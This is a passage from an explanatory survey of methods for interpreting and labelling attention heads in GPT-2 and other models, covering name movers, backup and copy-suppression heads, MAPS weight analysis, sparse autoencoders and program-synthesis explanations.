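The name movers' QK matrices direct an average of 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To test what the OV matrices copy, the researchers took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in over 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with under 20% for an average head.

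The S-inhibition heads would be much harder to label from their attention. They attend to the second "John", but what they pass on is partly the name and partly the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by copying the heads' outputs from sentences with different names or a different word order. With $P$ and $T$ equal to 1 when the position and name information are correct and −1 when they are reversed, the logit difference is roughly

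$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. In this circuit, the induction heads' output mainly helps to locate the first "John", which is unexpected because researchers knew these heads for continuing repeated text.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference stayed within 13% of the full model's. They also used the circuit to find a change to the prompt that causes more errors. If an added sentence mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", both names are repeated. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John.

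However, the circuit failed the hardest test. If it contained everything GPT-2 uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. A search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The researchers could not say what most of these sets had in common. The account also leaves out the MLP layers, although GPT-2 can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

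A label like "attends to the previous token" can be right about a head that is outside the circuit and plays no known part in completing names. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) assigns 36 of GPT-2 small's heads to the same seven classes, with ten listed as previous-token heads. Of the 36, 14 are not among the 26 heads in the circuit.

### Backup heads and what ablation can miss

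When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. They repeated their path patching on the altered model and found that other heads now supplied the answer. They named the eight strongest of these the backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four have more varied attention patterns. The negative name movers also changed. Head 10.7 had lowered the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's, but after the removal it slightly favoured the right name.

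A made-up example shows how an important head can appear unimportant:

| Source | Contribution before removal | Contribution after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 |
| Suppressing head | −1.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | 1.8 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The name movers supplied 3.0 of the logit difference, but removing them lowered it by only 0.2. Comparing only the totals before and after removal would therefore make these heads seem almost unimportant.

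A small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a head does nothing, because later heads may compensate for its removal. Path patching into the logits is less affected because it freezes the later heads. Removing several heads together can reveal a shared role, but only if the researcher already knows which ones to remove. Ablation can also lead researchers to include heads that contribute little to the intact model's answer. The backup heads, for example, are in the circuit mainly because of what they do when other heads are missing.

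Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backup components. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found weaker versions of one compensating mechanism in Pythia models trained without it.

### A head that suppresses copying

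GPT-2 often predicts that a word from earlier in the text will appear again, and head 10.7 suppresses such predictions. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and argue that it is the head's main role on all kinds of text. In the circuit for names, the head suppresses "Mary", which other heads are copying.

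They tested the two matrices separately. For the OV matrix, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. For the QK matrix, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a confident prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the same token 95.7% of the time. Matches were much weaker when they used token embeddings for both query and key, which suggests that the head wasn't just matching similar vectors. That was a possibility because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

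In these tests, each token's vector was the output of the first MLP layer, not the raw embedding. McDougall and colleagues justify this by noting that GPT-2's loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044 when they deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream after that layer. This supports Nanda's guess that later layers get a token's identity mostly from the first MLP layer.

To estimate how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. They kept what it copied from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% that the model most strongly predicted at the current position, according to the logit lens. From what remained, they kept only the part that directly lowered the logit of the same token. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the model's predictions with the originals, using the KL divergence $D$:

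$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{\bar D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. For example, if replacing the head's direct effect with its average moved the predictions by 0.0100, restricting the head to copy suppression would move them by 0.0023. The result was 88.1% for the 1% of tokens where the head matters most.

Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but 45% when measured by the size of the change at each token, ignoring its direction. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% under the restrictions on attention or on output, so zero isn't the right baseline.

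The test also keeps head 10.7's real attention weights on the tokens that pass the filter, whereas a reader who knew only the label would have to predict them. McDougall and colleagues ran a test closer to that by recalculating the attention from the predicted tokens alone, and recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitting two extra numbers for each token raised this to 61%. They acknowledge that they can't say exactly when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a word. The 76.9% is therefore good evidence about what the head does, but it overstates how well the label predicts the head's behaviour.

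Copy suppression partly explains why removing the name movers does so little damage. When nothing predicts "Mary", head 10.7 has nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the removal, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$, and calculated its share of the compensation as

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

In the made-up example, the suppressing head's share is 1.0 out of 2.8, or 36%. In GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers' share is 39%. Backup heads attend more to a name when the name movers are removed than when the name movers are copying it.

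A method that collects only the parts of the model that favour the right answer will leave out a head like 10.7. On average, though, this head lowers GPT-2's loss, and removing its direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

### Labels for heads that activate a neuron

It took detailed work to explain head 10.7, and GPT-2 small has 143 others. To label heads automatically, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, gave each head a single number by measuring its effect on one later neuron. The number is the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights,

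$$\text{head}_h(i) \cdot w_{\text{in}}$$

They chose neurons that strongly promote one token, like the " an" neuron, from the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they found the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They counted a head as active on a text if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean across heads. GPT-4 then described the difference between the texts on which a head was active and those on which it wasn't.

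Some labels are quite specific. For a neuron that promotes "number", one head is active in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases like "passport number". The neuron's own label would probably not include this distinction, since the neuron fires strongly in both cases.

To test a label, GPT-4 used it to predict whether the head would be active on each of ten new texts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The paper describes the score as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but the formula it prints is for a different quantity, so the exact meaning of 0.575 is uncertain. With only ten texts, scores for single heads are very noisy. If a head is active on five of the ten, random guessing would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The labels therefore contain some information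 on average, but a high score for a single label is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

Neo and colleagues also set heads to zero. As expected, this lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head had been active, but the drop was small. They suggest that similar heads or backup heads may have compensated.

GPT-4 wrote poor explanations for heads that respond to repetition. One such head was active when a text had repeated a phrase and was about to continue it. The texts that activated it each repeated a different phrase, so they had no words in common, and GPT-4 attributed the activity to more complex content. The prompt showed the texts but not where the head was attending, which made the relation between the two copies of a phrase hard to spot.

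Each of these labels also describes only how a head affects one neuron on texts that strongly activate that neuron, so the same head could need a different label for another neuron.

### Labels from the weights alone

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid the choice of texts by reading a head's OV matrix directly. Their method, MAPS, puts the embedding on one side of that matrix and the unembedding on the other:

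$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E^{\top}$$

The result has about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2. The entry for the pair "France" and "Paris" shows how much the head would raise the score of "Paris" if it attended to "France".

One can then check the head for a known relation $R$, such as country to capital, using a list of word pairs $(s, t)$. The score is the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that $s$ promotes most:

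$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \text{top}_k(s)\big]$$

Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10 for most relations in GPT-2 XL, and counted a head as implementing the relation if its score reached 15%. This threshold is well above chance, since a random token would be in the top ten only about 0.02% of the time.

They tested the scores by removing up to 150 of the heads that scored highest for a relation. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on other relations hardly changed. They report broadly similar results for the other models, including GPT-2 XL.

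MAPS can also label heads without a list of relations. For each head, it finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix stretches most, lists the five tokens each one promotes, and asks GPT-4o to find a pattern. GPT-4o found one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "year" to "decade". Human reviewers agreed with 80% of GPT-4o's judgements about whether there was a pattern. GPT-4o found far fewer patterns in the early layers, where heads may not work with directions that correspond to output tokens.

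Labels based on attention leave out what a head promotes, while these labels leave out where it attends. A head labelled "country to capital" would promote "Paris" if it attended to "France", but MAPS doesn't examine the QK matrix, so the head might seldom attend to countries at all. Elhelo and Geva found that the scores usually agreed strongly with heads' real outputs. In GPT-2 XL, the agreement sometimes dropped noticeably when a head could attend to the whole prompt instead of only the word in question.

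### Heads with several roles

In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that implemented at least one relation had relations from more than one of four categories: knowledge, language, translation, and simple operations such as copying. The share was 11% in the much larger Llama-3.1 70B. In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified all the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found, and 25 more heads that perform similar operations. It also found additional functions for the known heads.

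This does not necessarily contradict the claim that head 10.7 has one main role. MAPS lists what a head's weights would let it do with any token, while McDougall and colleagues measured what head 10.7 does on ordinary text, where some of those functions may rarely be used.

Researchers can try to separate a head's roles by training a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention layers. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) hosts a set from OpenAI with about 32,000 latents per layer, and a larger version with about 128,000. Each latent has one activation per token, so the usual methods of labelling apply. One can also trace that activation back to heads and positions. An attention layer's output is a sum over heads, so if $w$ is a latent's encoder vector, then, leaving out constants and any rescaling of the input,

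$$w \cdot \sum_h \text{head}_h(i) = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; w \cdot W^h_O W^h_V\, \tilde x_j$$

Each term measures how much one head contributed to the latent by attending to one earlier token. Two roles of the same head can appear as two latents with separate labels. But a latent can combine contributions from several heads, in which case its label doesn't describe any single head.

In March 2024, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating why a small model such as GPT-2 prefers one token to another. OpenAI's announcement, *Transformer Debugger*, says the tool identifies neurons, attention heads and autoencoder latents that contribute to a behaviour and shows automatically generated explanations of them. InfoQ (2024) reports that the release also included top-activating examples for all three.

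OpenAI wrote a separate explainer for attention heads. According to Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page, its labels follow the pattern "attends to X from Y". This format suits a unit that works on pairs of tokens, but it describes only where the head attends, so it would give heads 9.9 and 10.7 much the same label on sentences about Mary and John. The examples on the page don't show how accurate the labels are for GPT-2, because visitors had applied the explainer to residual-stream latents of Gemma-2B, which have no attention pattern.

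### First-layer heads that summarise the surrounding text

Some heads spread their attention so widely that neither "attends to X" nor "copies Y" describes them well. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found that six such heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small make sense when combined.

In the first layer, a head's input contains only the token and its position, so Gibson could split each attention weight approximately into a factor for position and a factor for content:

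$$A_{ij} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{ij}\; \text{content}_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i} \text{pos}_{im}\; \text{content}_{im}}$$

The approximation typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions. The position factor of the six heads declines slowly with distance, so they read a long stretch of text at once. The sum in the denominator then averages over many tokens and stays fairly stable from one text to another. If one treats it as a constant, each earlier token simply adds its own fixed amount to a neuron's input, weighted by distance:

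$$\text{input from the six heads} \approx \sum_{j} \text{pos}_j\; c(t_j)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the contribution of token $t$ to that neuron. One can calculate it for every token in the vocabulary from the weights, after measuring the denominators on a single sample text.

For neuron 704 in the first layer, the tokens with the most positive contributions include "UK", "favour", "centre" and "BBC". The most negative include "color", "center", "Texas" and "mom". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Every British or American word in the passage shifts its activation a little, so no single word determines it. Gibson found hundreds of neurons that respond to such properties of the surrounding text, including some that were inactive on the sample text.

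Reading $w_{\text{in}}$ against a token's own embedding would miss these neurons, because their evidence comes from other positions.

Gibson's analysis is limited to "the" as the current token, halfway through GPT-2's maximum text length. Three of the heads emphasise common function words to varying degrees, so their denominators vary with how many of these words a text contains, and computer code produces outliers. The method also depends on the heads being in the first layer, because later heads read vectors that already mix information from many tokens.

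### Labels written as programs

The newest test of head labels uses Python programs instead of English. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of which tokens a head attended to. It then wrote a program that takes a sentence and predicts the head's whole table of attention weights, and revised it once after seeing its best and worst predictions. The score compares the real weights $A$ with the predicted ones $\hat A$:

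$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 if the predicted and actual attention never overlap. On simple children's stories, the programs written for GPT-2 small's heads averaged 0.46. When Hayes and colleagues picked the best program for each head from their whole library, the average rose to 0.61 according to the paper's appendix, or 0.69 according to its main text. For 95.8% of heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Many heads evidently behave alike, but Claude also seldom found the best available description of the head it was analysing.

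A high score can hide the interesting part of a head's behaviour. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the first token at 95% of positions, which effectively switches it off, and attends to something useful at the other 5%. A program that always predicts the first token would score

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 2 \times 0.05} = 0.90$$

although it misses every position where the head does anything. This matters for GPT-2 small, because programs that attend mostly to the first token were the best fit for a substantial share of its heads.

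Unlike an English label, a program can replace the attention pattern it describes. Hayes and colleagues put the programs into the running model, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. In GPT-2, this raised perplexity less than setting the same heads to zero, at every proportion of heads tested. Programs from the wrong category did far worse than zeroing, and raised perplexity more than tenfold by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. But on question-answering tests, GPT-2 did about equally well with programs and with zeroed heads until roughly half of the heads had been replaced or zeroed, so good results on those tests don't show that the programs describe the heads correctly.

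The replacement also keeps each head's own OV matrix, so a program can pass without any information about what the head copies. Heads 9.9 and 10.7 could share a program. A full test would have to replace both parts.

Testing a program against real attention weights prevents the explainer from passing just by remembering published research. An AI agent asked to rediscover a famous circuit could pass that way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name-completion circuit by citing earlier work and tutorials. GPT-5 credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also gives 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard induction heads, whereas Wang and colleagues found that 5.5 and 6.9 were the clear cases and 5.8 was weaker. An agent's account of a head that nobody has described would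 be better evidence of its ability, but researchers would have no published answer to check it against.
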